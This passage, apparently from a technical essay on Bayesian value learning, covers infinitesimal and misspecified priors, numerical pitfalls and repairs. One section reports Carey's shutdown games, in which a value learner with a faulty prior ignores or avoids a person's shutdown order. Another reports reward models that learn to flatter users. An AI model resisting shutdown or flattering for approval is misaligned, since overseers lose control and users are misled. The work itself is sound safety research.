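A program that keeps powers up to εᵏ stores k + 1 coefficients for each number. To multiply two numbers, it needs (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 products of coefficients, because it skips those whose combined power is above k. For k = 2, there are six:

(a₀ + a₁ε + a₂ε²)(b₀ + b₁ε + b₂ε²) ≈ a₀b₀ + (a₀b₁ + a₁b₀)ε + (a₀b₂ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₀)ε²

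| Highest power kept | Coefficients per number | Products per multiplication | Coefficients for 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary numbers) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| ε | 2 | 3 | 2,000 |
| ε² | 3 | 6 | 3,000 |
| ε³ | 4 | 10 | 4,000 |
| ε¹⁰ | 11 | 66 | 11,000 |

A lexicographic list of k + 1 distributions takes up the same space. It takes up less if each candidate appears on only one level, since the program can then store one probability and a level number for each candidate. Updating also takes less computation than the table suggests, because an ordinary likelihood such as 0.9 multiplies each coefficient once. The full number of products is needed only when the likelihood also contains infinitesimals, as it did when slips had probability √ε. The shutdown proposal by Benavoli and colleagues needs only a pair of numbers for each option. The arithmetic is therefore manageable for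 a finite list of candidates.

Suppose the three candidates have the priors used earlier, and the person once picks B over the lottery with q = 0.6.

| θ | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior, up to ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.5ε | 0.1 | 0.05 − 0.05ε | 0.5 − 4.5ε + 36ε² |
| 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5ε | 0.1 | 0.05 − 0.05ε | 0.5 − 4.5ε + 36ε² |
| 0.8 | ε | 0.9 | 0.9ε | 9ε − 72ε² |
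| Total | 1 | | 0.1 + 0.8ε | 1 |

To divide by the total, 0.1 + 0.8ε, the program rewrites it as 0.1 × (1 + 8ε) and replaces 1/(1 + 8ε) with 1 − 8ε + 64ε².

The coefficients grow quickly. After seven choices of B, the posterior of 0.8 is about 4.8 million ε minus 22.9 trillion ε². This is still a positive infinitesimal, but if the designer later sets ε to one in a million, the truncated series gives about −18, when the correct value is about 0.83. The series is accurate only if ε is far smaller than one over the odds ratio, so the designer can't leave the size of ε open and fill in a real number later.

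Truncation can also remove candidates. Suppose 0.7 has a prior of ε, 0.9 has ε² and 0.95 has ε³, with the rest of the probability on 0.2 and 0.5. A program that drops every term beyond ε² stores the prior of 0.95 as zero. If the machine then learns for certain that θ is above 0.6, the exact posterior of 0.7 is 1/(1 + ε + ε²), which is 1 − ε to order ε². The program instead computes 1/(1 + ε), which is 1 − ε + ε² to the same order. Dividing by ε has turned the missing ε³ into an error in the ε² term, which the program keeps. If the machine learns that θ is above 0.92, the program must divide 0 by 0.

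The bounded format handles both cases correctly because it can store ε³ by itself. But with three coefficients, it rounds 1 − ε³ to 1, so if the last candidate's prior is ε³, a program that computes it by subtracting all the others from 1 will get zero.

### Software and what it was tested on

*Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (Jacobs, 2021) presents a small system, written in Julia, that keeps only the leading term of each number, as a coefficient and an exponent. It is meant for probabilistic programs, which draw random values and condition on observations. In one example, the program draws a person's height from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.7 metres and flips a coin. If the coin lands heads, the program conditions on a measurement of exactly 2 metres. Many existing languages do this by multiplying by a probability density. Densities have units, so the computed average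 height changes if the programmer switches to centimetres.

Jacobs replaces the exact measurement with an interval of infinitesimal width. Runs with a measurement then have infinitesimal weight, runs without one have ordinary weight, and the average is close to 1.7 metres or 170 centimetres, as it should be. Storing only the leading term of each number takes little computation but is sometimes too inaccurate. For example, ε²/((ε + ε²) − ε) equals 1, but the program stores ε + ε² as ε and then divides by zero. Jacobs tested only small examples and left more powerful sampling methods for future work.

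Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, objects that shrinking intervals can give an answer for each observation without those answers forming a coherent conditional distribution. Saad instead conditions on the value of a fixed function of the random quantities, which requires no infinitesimals. The article develops the mathematics but doesn't build a programming language. To apply the method to a report that two utilities are exactly equal, a designer would still have to choose the function, such as their difference or ratio.

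Benci, Cococcioni and Fiaschi tested bounded algorithmic numbers on Markov chains, systems that move at random between a fixed set of states. One chain has five states and can enter the fifth only from the second, with infinitesimal probability ε. If it always leaves the fifth state at the next step, it spends about 0.173ε of its time there in the long run, which agrees with the exact answer from symbolic software. If the probability of leaving is also ε, the share is about 0.148, which is not infinitesimal.

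Their results with matrices are mixed. They accurately factorised a random 5 × 5 matrix by the Cholesky method, which Gaussian-process software often uses, but the method needs square roots, and √ε isn't a bounded algorithmic number. In an 8 × 8 problem, the correct answer was ε + 2ε² + 9ε³. The first two coefficients were right from the second iteration, but the third varied between about 2.8 and 11.7 before stopping at 8.4. When they inverted a 3 × 3 matrix with a standard routine, one entry that should have been infinite, about 0.031α, came out as −1.3 × 10¹⁶. The matrix's eigenvalues ranged from infinitesimal to infinite, so rounding errors in the coefficients could be infinitely larger than the quantities they affected. A Gaussian-process prior with variances on several levels could produce the same kind of matrix.

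Benci, Cococcioni and Fiaschi report that symbolic software already performs poorly on 8 × 8 systems of equations, so fixed-length numbers are more practical for larger problems. In *Speeding Up Non-archimedean Numerical Computations Using AVX-512 SIMD Instructions*, Fiaschi, Rossi and colleagues accelerated a library for bounded algorithmic numbers with processor instructions that act on many values at once. Yaroslav Sergeyev's older grossone method has applications in optimisation, differential equations and machine learning. None of the tests described here involved learning a person's preferences.

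### Sampling one level at a time

In the long run, the second version of the five-state chain spends about 15% of its time in the fifth state, but a simulation that starts elsewhere would typically need a number of steps proportional to 1/ε to enter it. No simulation of ordinary length would reach that state, although the algebra gives the correct 15% share.

A value learner that samples its hypotheses can draw only from the standard part of the prior, because random number generators use ordinary distributions. With the three candidates, it draws 0.2 and 0.5 about half the time each and never draws 0.8. The designer can run a separate sampler for each level, which multiplies the work by k + 1. To combine the runs into one posterior, the machine also needs the probability of the person's choices under each level. Markov chain Monte Carlo is practical largely because it avoids computing that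 probability.

Sampling error also keeps the machine from detecting most of the ties that the second level is meant to break. When q is 0.35, B should be exactly as good as the lottery, but the average of 10,000 samples is typically off by about 0.0015, so the machine will prefer one or the other by chance and never use the second level. The old concert ticket is an exception, because keeping it and discarding it have equal utility in every first-level sample.

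Sampling can also easily miss a candidate with an ordinary prior probability of one in a million. The chance that 10,000 independent samples from the prior all miss it is 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. An even chance of finding it takes about 693,000 samples, and a 95% chance takes about three million. Many experiments use far fewer. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* drew 200, 500 and 1,000 samples in its three environments after 100 warm-up steps, and kept every second sample.

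Whether this matters depends on when the machine samples. If it draws 10,000 candidates from the prior once and then only changes their weights, it can never recover a candidate it missed, whatever the person does. But the sampler in the apprenticeship experiments started from scratch at every step, using all the demonstrations. If the machine does the same after seven choices of B, the candidate 0.8 has a posterior probability of 0.83, and a sampler that moves freely between candidates will find it quickly. If that candidate's prior is ε, its posterior is still infinitesimal, and the new run misses it again.

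The designer can also sample the improbable candidate, 0.8, on purpose. If the program draws each of the three values a third of the time, it can compensate by giving each sample of 0.8 a weight of three in a million. The same method works when the candidate's probability is ε, with a weight of 3ε, but Jacobs's sampler ignores weights infinitesimally smaller than the largest, so these samples would never affect its estimate.

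### How approximation restores the zeros

Even when a prior follows Cromwell's rule, the program that uses it can break the rule. When a developer applies the Laplace approximation only to a reward model's last layer, the other layers stay fixed, so any utility function that the last layer can't produce from their output has probability zero, although nobody decided to exclude it. Replacing a posterior with a single normal curve also gives probability zero to values that had point masses, such as θ = 0 in the phone example, because a normal curve gives each individual value probability zero.

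Exact observations can eliminate every sample. Saad gives the example of a program that draws a number from the standard normal distribution and then observes that its square is 4. The number must be 2 or −2, with equal probability, but random draws practically never hit either value. Some systems give every sample a weight of zero without reporting an error, and others require the programmer to add artificial noise, which changes the model. A machine that sampled two utilities from a continuous prior and then received a report that they were exactly equal would have the same problem.

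Pruning sets probabilities to zero more directly. Suppose a program saves time by dropping every candidate whose probability is below 0.001. If the candidate 0.8 had a prior of one in a million, the program would drop it at the start, although five choices of B would have raised its probability to 0.056. The program would also drop every candidate with an infinitesimal probability. A safer program would set such candidates aside with their original priors and recalculate their probabilities from time to time.

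Rounding can also reduce a probability to zero over many updates. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Suppose 0.8 starts with a probability of one in a million, and somebody else uses the person's account and picks the lottery 45 times. The probability of 0.8 should fall to about 10⁻⁴⁹, but the computer rounds it to zero. In exact arithmetic, 52 choices of B would then make 0.8 more likely than not, but the rounded probability stays at zero whatever the person chooses. An infinitesimal prior has the same problem, because the coefficient of ε is also a floating-point number and would reach zero after about 50 choices of the lottery. Storing the logarithm of each probability solves the problem for ordinary priors, since −49 is well within the range of 32-bit arithmetic.

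A program can detect zeros caused by pruning or rounding if it keeps the designer's original list of candidate utility functions and flags any whose stored probability is zero although its prior and likelihoods were all positive. This check can't find a utility function that the fixed layers of a reward model excluded, because that function was never on the list.

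## Finding and repairing a prior that left out the true utility function

If a designer leaves the person's true utility function θ off the list of candidates, the prior is misspecified because it gives θ probability zero. The machine still updates as usual, and it often grows more confident in one of the wrong candidates as it sees more choices. The posterior doesn't show that a candidate is missing, so the designer has to look for the fault by other means and then change the prior.

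### Where the posterior goes instead

Suppose her θ is 0.6 and the designer lists only 0.5 and 0.95. The machine asks her ten times to choose between B and the lottery with q = 0.55. She prefers B and picks it 90% of the time, as a person with θ = 0.95 would, whereas someone with θ = 0.5 would usually pick the lottery. She picks B about nine times, which multiplies the odds on 0.95 by 9⁸, or about 43 million. The machine is now almost certain of the candidate that is further from the truth. If it later chooses for her between B and a lottery with q = 0.9, it gives her B, and she loses 0.3. If it had settled on 0.5, she would have lost at most 0.1 in any single choice.

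Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior of a misspecified model ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) identifies them as the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For a single question, the divergence is

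D(θ) = [sum over her possible choices c of P(c) × ln(P(c) / P(c | θ))]

where P(c) is the true probability of the choice and P(c | θ) is the probability that the candidate gives it. A candidate that correctly predicts which option she prefers has a divergence of 0. One that gets it wrong has a divergence of 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. When the questions vary, the average over all of them decides which candidate wins. If most lotteries have q = 0.55, the machine settles on 0.95, and if most have q = 0.7, it settles on 0.5. The distance between a candidate and the true θ doesn't appear in the formula.

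In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a similar result for models in which the unknown can be a whole curve, and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates.

Berk also found that several hypotheses can be equally close to the truth, in which case the posterior may never converge. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) illustrates this with a model that allows only two probabilities for an event, 0.2 and 0.8, when the true probability is near the middle. The same thing happens if the person is indifferent between B and the lottery with q = 0.5, while the machine considers only θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8. If she picks at random 100 times, there is a 37% chance that she will choose one option at least ten more times than the other. The machine then gives one value of θ odds of at least 3.5 billion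 to one, although both are equally wrong. In the paper's example, the problem disappears once the model allows every probability from 0.2 to 0.8.

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that a Bayesian's beliefs will converge to the truth with probability 1. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that this theorem doesn't apply when the learner's prior gives the truth probability zero, because the probability in the theorem is the learner's own.

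More data doesn't generally help either, according to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of methods for coping with wrong models. One such method raises the likelihood to a power w below 1. With w = 1/2, each choice would multiply the odds by three instead of nine, so the machine would become overconfident more slowly. But a candidate that started with probability zero would stay at zero.

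### Carey's shutdown games

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey asked whether a value learner with a faulty prior would obey an order to shut down. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games. Carey built several small games and worked out what the learner would do in each.

In the first game, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the person and a risky one worth 2 − 52k, where k is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error, which makes the machine use 2 + 52k instead. A faulty machine accounts for uncertainty about k but not for the possibility that its formula is wrong. It values the risky action at 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that action whatever she recommends.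 The machine is faulty and k = 1 in 5% of cases, which contribute −2.5 to her expected utility. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9.

Carey then changed the game in several ways to see whether a shutdown order could prevent the loss.

| Change to the game | What the faulty machine does when k = 1 | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | Takes the risky action | Negative |
| She can order a shutdown, worth 0 | Ignores the order | Negative |
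| The machine's code forces it to obey the order | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Forced obedience, but the machine can avoid the state in which she can give the order | Avoids that state | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a machine without the fault | 0 |
| As above, but the reward equals what the machine expects from carrying on, and avoiding the order costs it a little | Shuts down | 0.9 |
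| As above, but avoiding the order gains it a little | Avoids the order | Negative |

She gets 0.9 by recommending the safe action and then ordering a shutdown if the machine heads for the risky one. A machine with the correct formula takes the safe action and earns her 1, while a faulty one shuts down and earns her nothing. When the machine can avoid the order, it does so because its model includes the chance that she will mistakenly stop an action it rates very highly. In the last two games, the compensating reward follows the principle of utility indifference. The outcome is sensitive to small differences in reward. With the figures in the 2018 version of Carey's paper, it depends on whether the machine loses or gains 0.01 by avoiding the order.

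Earlier theorems about deference assumed that the machine's posterior was correct, so they didn't cover these games. The games show that a faulty prior can remove the incentive to obey, but not how often this would happen in practice. Carey chose a severe error with a large loss, and he notes that other faults in the prior could have the same effect.

With these numbers, a small ordinary probability on the correct formula would have made the second game safe. The machine assumes that she chooses at random less than 1% of the time. If the figure is 1% and half of those random choices are shutdown orders, she would order a shutdown with probability 0.005 when the risky action is worth 54 or 2, and with probability 0.995 when it is worth −50. The order would multiply the odds on −50 by 199. A machine that started with a probability of more than about 0.6% for the correct formula would obey,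 but one that started with an infinitesimal probability would not.

Carey doesn't think designers can rely on this remedy, because the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and exact Bayesian reasoning over every possible world and value function is intractable. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains large errors. The machine also needs some reason not to remove the module. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites this argument as a limit on what uncertainty about values can achieve.

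Deference can also fail when the prior is sound. The forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the off-switch game from one round to 100. If the person rejects the machine's first proposal and tells it to shut down, the machine does nothing for a round and then proposes something else, because it could still be useful in the remaining 99 rounds. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this, because "shut down" then means that the person wants none of the alternatives. A commenter on the post considers misspecification the more important problem, arguing that human mistakes do little harm if the machine knows exactly what kind of mistakes people make and its prior covers their values.

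### How much a wrong model distorts the values

Even a tiny error in the model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred utility function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this for tasks with continuous actions in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any set of observed choices and any assumed model of the person, there is a true pattern of behaviour, arbitrarily close to the model, that makes the squared error of the inference exceed half the largest squared distance between any two candidate utility functions. The construction is contrived because it changes the person's behaviour only at the actions that happen to be in the data, and Hong and colleagues doubt that it would arise in practice.

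*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert whose behaviour matches values close to, but not the same as, her true ones. The machine then performs about as well in new settings as the expert does. If the only mistake is about how noisy she is, the loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mistake does very little harm. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when the assumed decision model is wrong, the inferred values are still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

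Errors grow when a machine searches for options that its learned values rate highly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents a misspecified reward as α times the true acceptability of an answer plus (1 − α) times a spurious feature, with α between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5, plain answers are acceptable 80% of the time, and flattering ones 60% of the time. If the spurious feature is 1 for flattery and 0 otherwise, plain answers score 0.4 on average and flattering answers score 0.8. A system trained to maximise the score will flatter, and its answers will be acceptable 60% of the time instead of 80%. The paper gives an example in which maximising the reward makes answers less acceptable even though the reward looked predictive during training.

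A learner's own actions can also keep its errors from being corrected. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that when actions affect the data, which hypotheses fit best depends on those actions. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this idea to language models. A model that can't represent the difference between approval and accuracy may flatter its users, receive approval, and treat it as evidence that its answers were right. In behaviour of this kind, which Xu and colleagues call rationalizable, the agent's actions produce data that favour a wrong model, and that model justifies the actions. They tested six families of language models and report that the boundaries between safe and unsafe behaviour matched their theory.

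Their remedy conflicts with Cromwell's rule because they want developers to make the system unable to represent unsafe beliefs. That amounts to a deliberate assignment of zero probability, like the built-in priority of obeying in the shutdown proposal by Benavoli and colleagues.

### Checking predictions against choices

A predictive check compares the person's choices with the model's predictions. With only 0.2 and 0.5 on the list, her seven choices of B at q = 0.6 looked like seven slips, which together had a probability of one in ten million.

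The designer can check the model by counting apparent slips. Among seven choices, the average is 0.7 if the model is right, and four or more occur only 0.27% of the time. If θ is really 0.8, four or more occur 99.7% of the time, so an alarm set at four would detect nearly every case of this fault and seldom go off falsely. An alarm for any low-probability sequence of choices wouldn't work, because every long sequence has a low probability. Even under the correct model, a particular run of 100 choices with ten slips has a probability of about one in 130 trillion.

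But the check covers only the questions that the machine has asked. If θ is 0.8 and every lottery has a q below 0.5, a machine that has settled on 0.5 predicts her choices correctly, apart from ordinary slips. It would pass the check even after a million choices and still give her the wrong option when q is 0.7. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly says that a reward model's good fit to existing labels doesn't show that it is reliable on the cases that optimisation will lead to.

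A few choices that reveal the error can also go unnoticed among many ordinary ones. Suppose that 45 of 50 lotteries have a q below 0.5 and the other five have q = 0.6. A machine that has settled on 0.5 will count about nine apparent slips instead of the expected five. At least nine would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so a conventional 5% test would miss the fault. Sorting the slips by question reveals the fault, because four or more slips among the five lotteries with q = 0.6 would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 trials.

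A machine that also estimates the slip rate can treat a missing hypothesis as carelessness. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a robot arm that estimates how well its hypotheses explain a person's guidance, and learns less when none of them explains it. The method worked in experiments with people, but the paper acknowledges that the robot can mistake a missing hypothesis for slight noise. The robot also can't tell whether the list of goals or the model of human error is at fault. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a diagnosis of what the teaching left unclear to choose the robot's next questions, which seems more useful than only learning less from unexplained guidance.

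Carey describes a fault that no check on recorded choices could detect. Under a proposal called policy mixing, the machine follows the person's suggestions for a trial period, then acts on its own only if its model has accurately predicted those suggestions. Suppose its software records a good action and a bad one under the same label, and always performs the bad one when the machine selects that label. The person keeps suggesting the good action, the machine predicts the label with perfect accuracy, and after the trial it performs the bad action indefinitely.

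### Keeping some probability in reserve

Instead of waiting for a check to fail, the designer can mix the main prior with a much broader one. Give the broad prior, or reserve, a weight of δ. The mixture gives the data D a probability of

P(D) = (1 − δ) × P_main(D) + δ × P_reserve(D)

Neither term is negative, so P(D) is at least (1 − δ) × P_main(D). Statisticians often measure predictive accuracy by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Over a sequence of choices, the total loss is −ln P(D). Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

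−ln P(D) ≤ −ln P_main(D) + ln(1/(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.01, the mixture's total loss can exceed the main prior's by at most 0.01005, however many choices she makes. By the same reasoning with the second term, it can exceed the reserve's by at most ln(1/δ), which is about 4.6, or roughly the extra loss from predicting two of her choices wrongly. If δ were infinitesimal, the first bound would be infinitesimal too, but the second would be infinite, and the machine could never use its reserve on noisy choices.

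For example, suppose the main prior assigns probability 1/2 each to θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.5, and the reserve is uniform on θ from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the person always picks B over the lottery with q = 0.6.

| Choices of B in a row | Probability of the reserve | Estimate of θ with the reserve | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
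| 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

After three choices, the machine would give her B. A point mass on 0.8 could produce the same result, but the reserve only needs to include a region of values that predict her choices well. It could also be spread evenly over the whole circle of preferences. A sixth of its weight would then fall on the arc where A is best and C is worst, and the machine would need at most one more choice of B before the reserve became more probable than the main prior.

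Reserving prior probability for extra hypotheses doesn't help if none of them can describe the person's preferences. If she likes B only on rainy days, and the machine doesn't record the weather, no θ is correct. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper version of this problem. An assistance game represents uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether a utility function is the right way to describe her values.

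### A hypothesis that none of the others is true

A catch-all hypothesis is meant to cover everything the designer failed to list. The designer can easily give it a prior of 0.01, but the machine also needs its likelihood, and "something else is true" doesn't predict any particular choice.

The designer could let the catch-all predict every choice with probability 1/2. Seven choices of B then have a probability of 1/128 under the catch-all and one in ten million under the listed candidates, so the odds on the catch-all rise to about 790 to 1. The machine can infer from this that its list is inadequate, but not what she wants. Without utilities for A, B and C it can't calculate an expected utility, so the designer has to add a rule for this case, such as asking her or stopping.

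A coin-flip catch-all is also a weak competitor. Under the 90% error model, it overtakes the best listed candidate only if that candidate mispredicts more than about 27% of her choices. In the 50 lotteries described above, the candidate mispredicted 18%, so the catch-all would fall further behind as the data accumulated.

Giving the catch-all a high likelihood after seeing the data isn't a solution, because the probabilities that a hypothesis gives to the 128 possible sequences of seven choices must add up to 1. A catch-all that assigned probability 1 to whichever sequence occurred would in effect give every sequence a probability of 1, for a total of 128. Its probability would rise relative to the correct candidate's whatever she chose.

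### Enlarging the list after a failed check

Once a check has failed, the designer can add new candidates. If the machine kept a record of her choices, it can recalculate as though they had been on the list from the start. If θ = 0.8 has a prior of 0.01, the seven choices of B that revealed the fault raise its odds to about 48,000 to 1.

Reusing the data in this way favours candidates invented to fit them. A designer could add the hypothesis "she picks B on exactly these seven occasions", which would fit the data better than θ = 0.8 but be worthless for predicting anything else. It is safer to fix the new candidate and its prior first, then test it only on later choices. The delay is short, because from odds of 1 to 99, three more choices of B make θ = 0.8 the most probable candidate.

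A larger set of hypotheses can still omit the true utility function. Jewson warns that misspecification remains possible even in very complex models, and that greater flexibility can make a model harder to interpret and compute. As a compromise, the 2020 robot paper suggests using a small set of hypotheses by default and switching to a richer one when nothing in the small set explains what the person does.

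### Working with sets of probabilities

Reserves and larger lists still rely on some hypothesis being true, or close to it. Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to avoid that assumption. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed it as a theory of reinforcement learning, and nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes it as designed for the "nonrealizable" setting, in which the true distribution may not belong to the agent's model class.

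The starting point is the credal set, a set of probability distributions that replaces a single one. A hypothesis can then be partial, such as "θ is at least 0.55, and she picks the option she prefers at least 80% of the time". Her slips may follow any pattern, and may depend on things like her mood or the weather. An ordinary Bayesian machine would need a hypothesis for each pattern and a probability for each hypothesis. With a credal set, the claim is correct as long as the true pattern is in the set. Kosoy and Appel use a more general object, the infradistribution.

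Since a set doesn't give a single expected utility, the machine ranks each option by its worst expected utility over the set. If it knows only that θ is at least 0.55, it values B at 0.55 and gives her the lottery with q = 0.6, although B would be better for most of the remaining values of θ. If it learns that θ is at least 0.65, it gives her B. This rule makes the machine cautious even about unlikely possibilities, and it may turn down free information, as Neth warned of such machines.

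The approach weakens the assumption that the truth is one of the listed distributions, requiring only that at least one of the sets contain it. If the designer's only set limits θ to at most 0.5, the approach does not help a person with θ = 0.8.

### Different values with different errors

All of these repairs concern the list of utility functions. Stuart Armstrong argues in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that almost all of the difficulty lies instead in the rule that connects preferences to behaviour. Without such a rule, he says, a prior over preferences is of little use to the machine. A rule that treats people as rational apart from random noise would be false, and saying only that they are "biased" is true but too vague to use.

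The person who picks B seven times could be any of these three people:

| u(A) | u(B) | u(C) | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | She picks the option she prefers 90% of the time |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | She picks the option she prefers 10% of the time |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | She has no preference, but out of habit picks B 90% of the time when q is below 0.8, and the lottery 90% of the time when q is above 0.8 |

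The three explanations give the same probability to her choice for every lottery with q other than 0.8, so her choices between B and those lotteries never change the explanations' relative probabilities. If the designer gives each explanation a prior of 1/3, the prior obeys Cromwell's rule and includes the truth. Yet the machine's average estimate is 0.5 for each of A, B and C, and it stays there after a million choices.

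The problem extends beyond this one example. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that if a machine learns values and behaviour together from the same data, and favours explanations that are simple overall, there will always be degenerate solutions that fit. So a prior that favours simple explanations, such as one based on program length, doesn't remove the ambiguity.

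A mistaken rule can also make harmful actions look helpful. Armstrong's example is a machine that gives somebody heroin, sees her ask for more, and concludes that she wanted it. Rohin Shah replied in the comments that a machine playing an assistance game optimally would have no reason to manipulate its own learning in this way, because it would maximise expected reward under a fixed prior. But he agreed that such a machine could learn the wrong preferences and act on them, which is enough to support Armstrong's point about the rule.

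The best answer to Armstrong is that designers can add assumptions and test some of them. Assuming that she picks her preferred option more than half the time rules out the second explanation. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests collecting data on behaviour in tasks with known rewards. For example, the machine could ask her 20 times to choose between £10 and £5. If she takes the £10 18 times, the odds against her being someone who picks her preferred option only 10% of the time rise by a factor of 9¹⁶, or nearly two quadrillion. This inference assumes that she prefers more money to less and that she chooses between A, B and C the same way she chooses between sums of money.

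Observing her in different situations also helps. Skalse and Abate report earlier work showing that data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that rewards learned from sufficiently varied environments carry over to new ones, even if those environments don't fully reveal the rewards. A machine may therefore be able to act well without knowing exactly why she chooses as she does.

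The rule also doesn't have to be perfect. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming ordinary noise when people were irrational in some other way led to very poor inferences. But in many cases, knowing the type of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, was enough, even without knowing its exact strength. Hong and colleagues proved that the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the true and assumed behaviour, where c is a positive constant. They assume that the logarithm of each choice's probability is a strongly concave function of the unknown values. Roughly, once raising the value of chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Many common biases met this condition in their experiments, but they also give a simple navigation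 task that violates it.

These results weaken Armstrong's objection but don't refute it, because each depends on a contingent claim about how people choose. Under a strict reading of Cromwell's rule, the designer can't give any such claim probability 1, so explanations like the second and third must have nonzero probability. The machine can still act on the first if the designer gives the others a combined prior of one in a trillion, or an infinitesimal one. Where no evidence can tell the three apart, the designer has to make that judgement.
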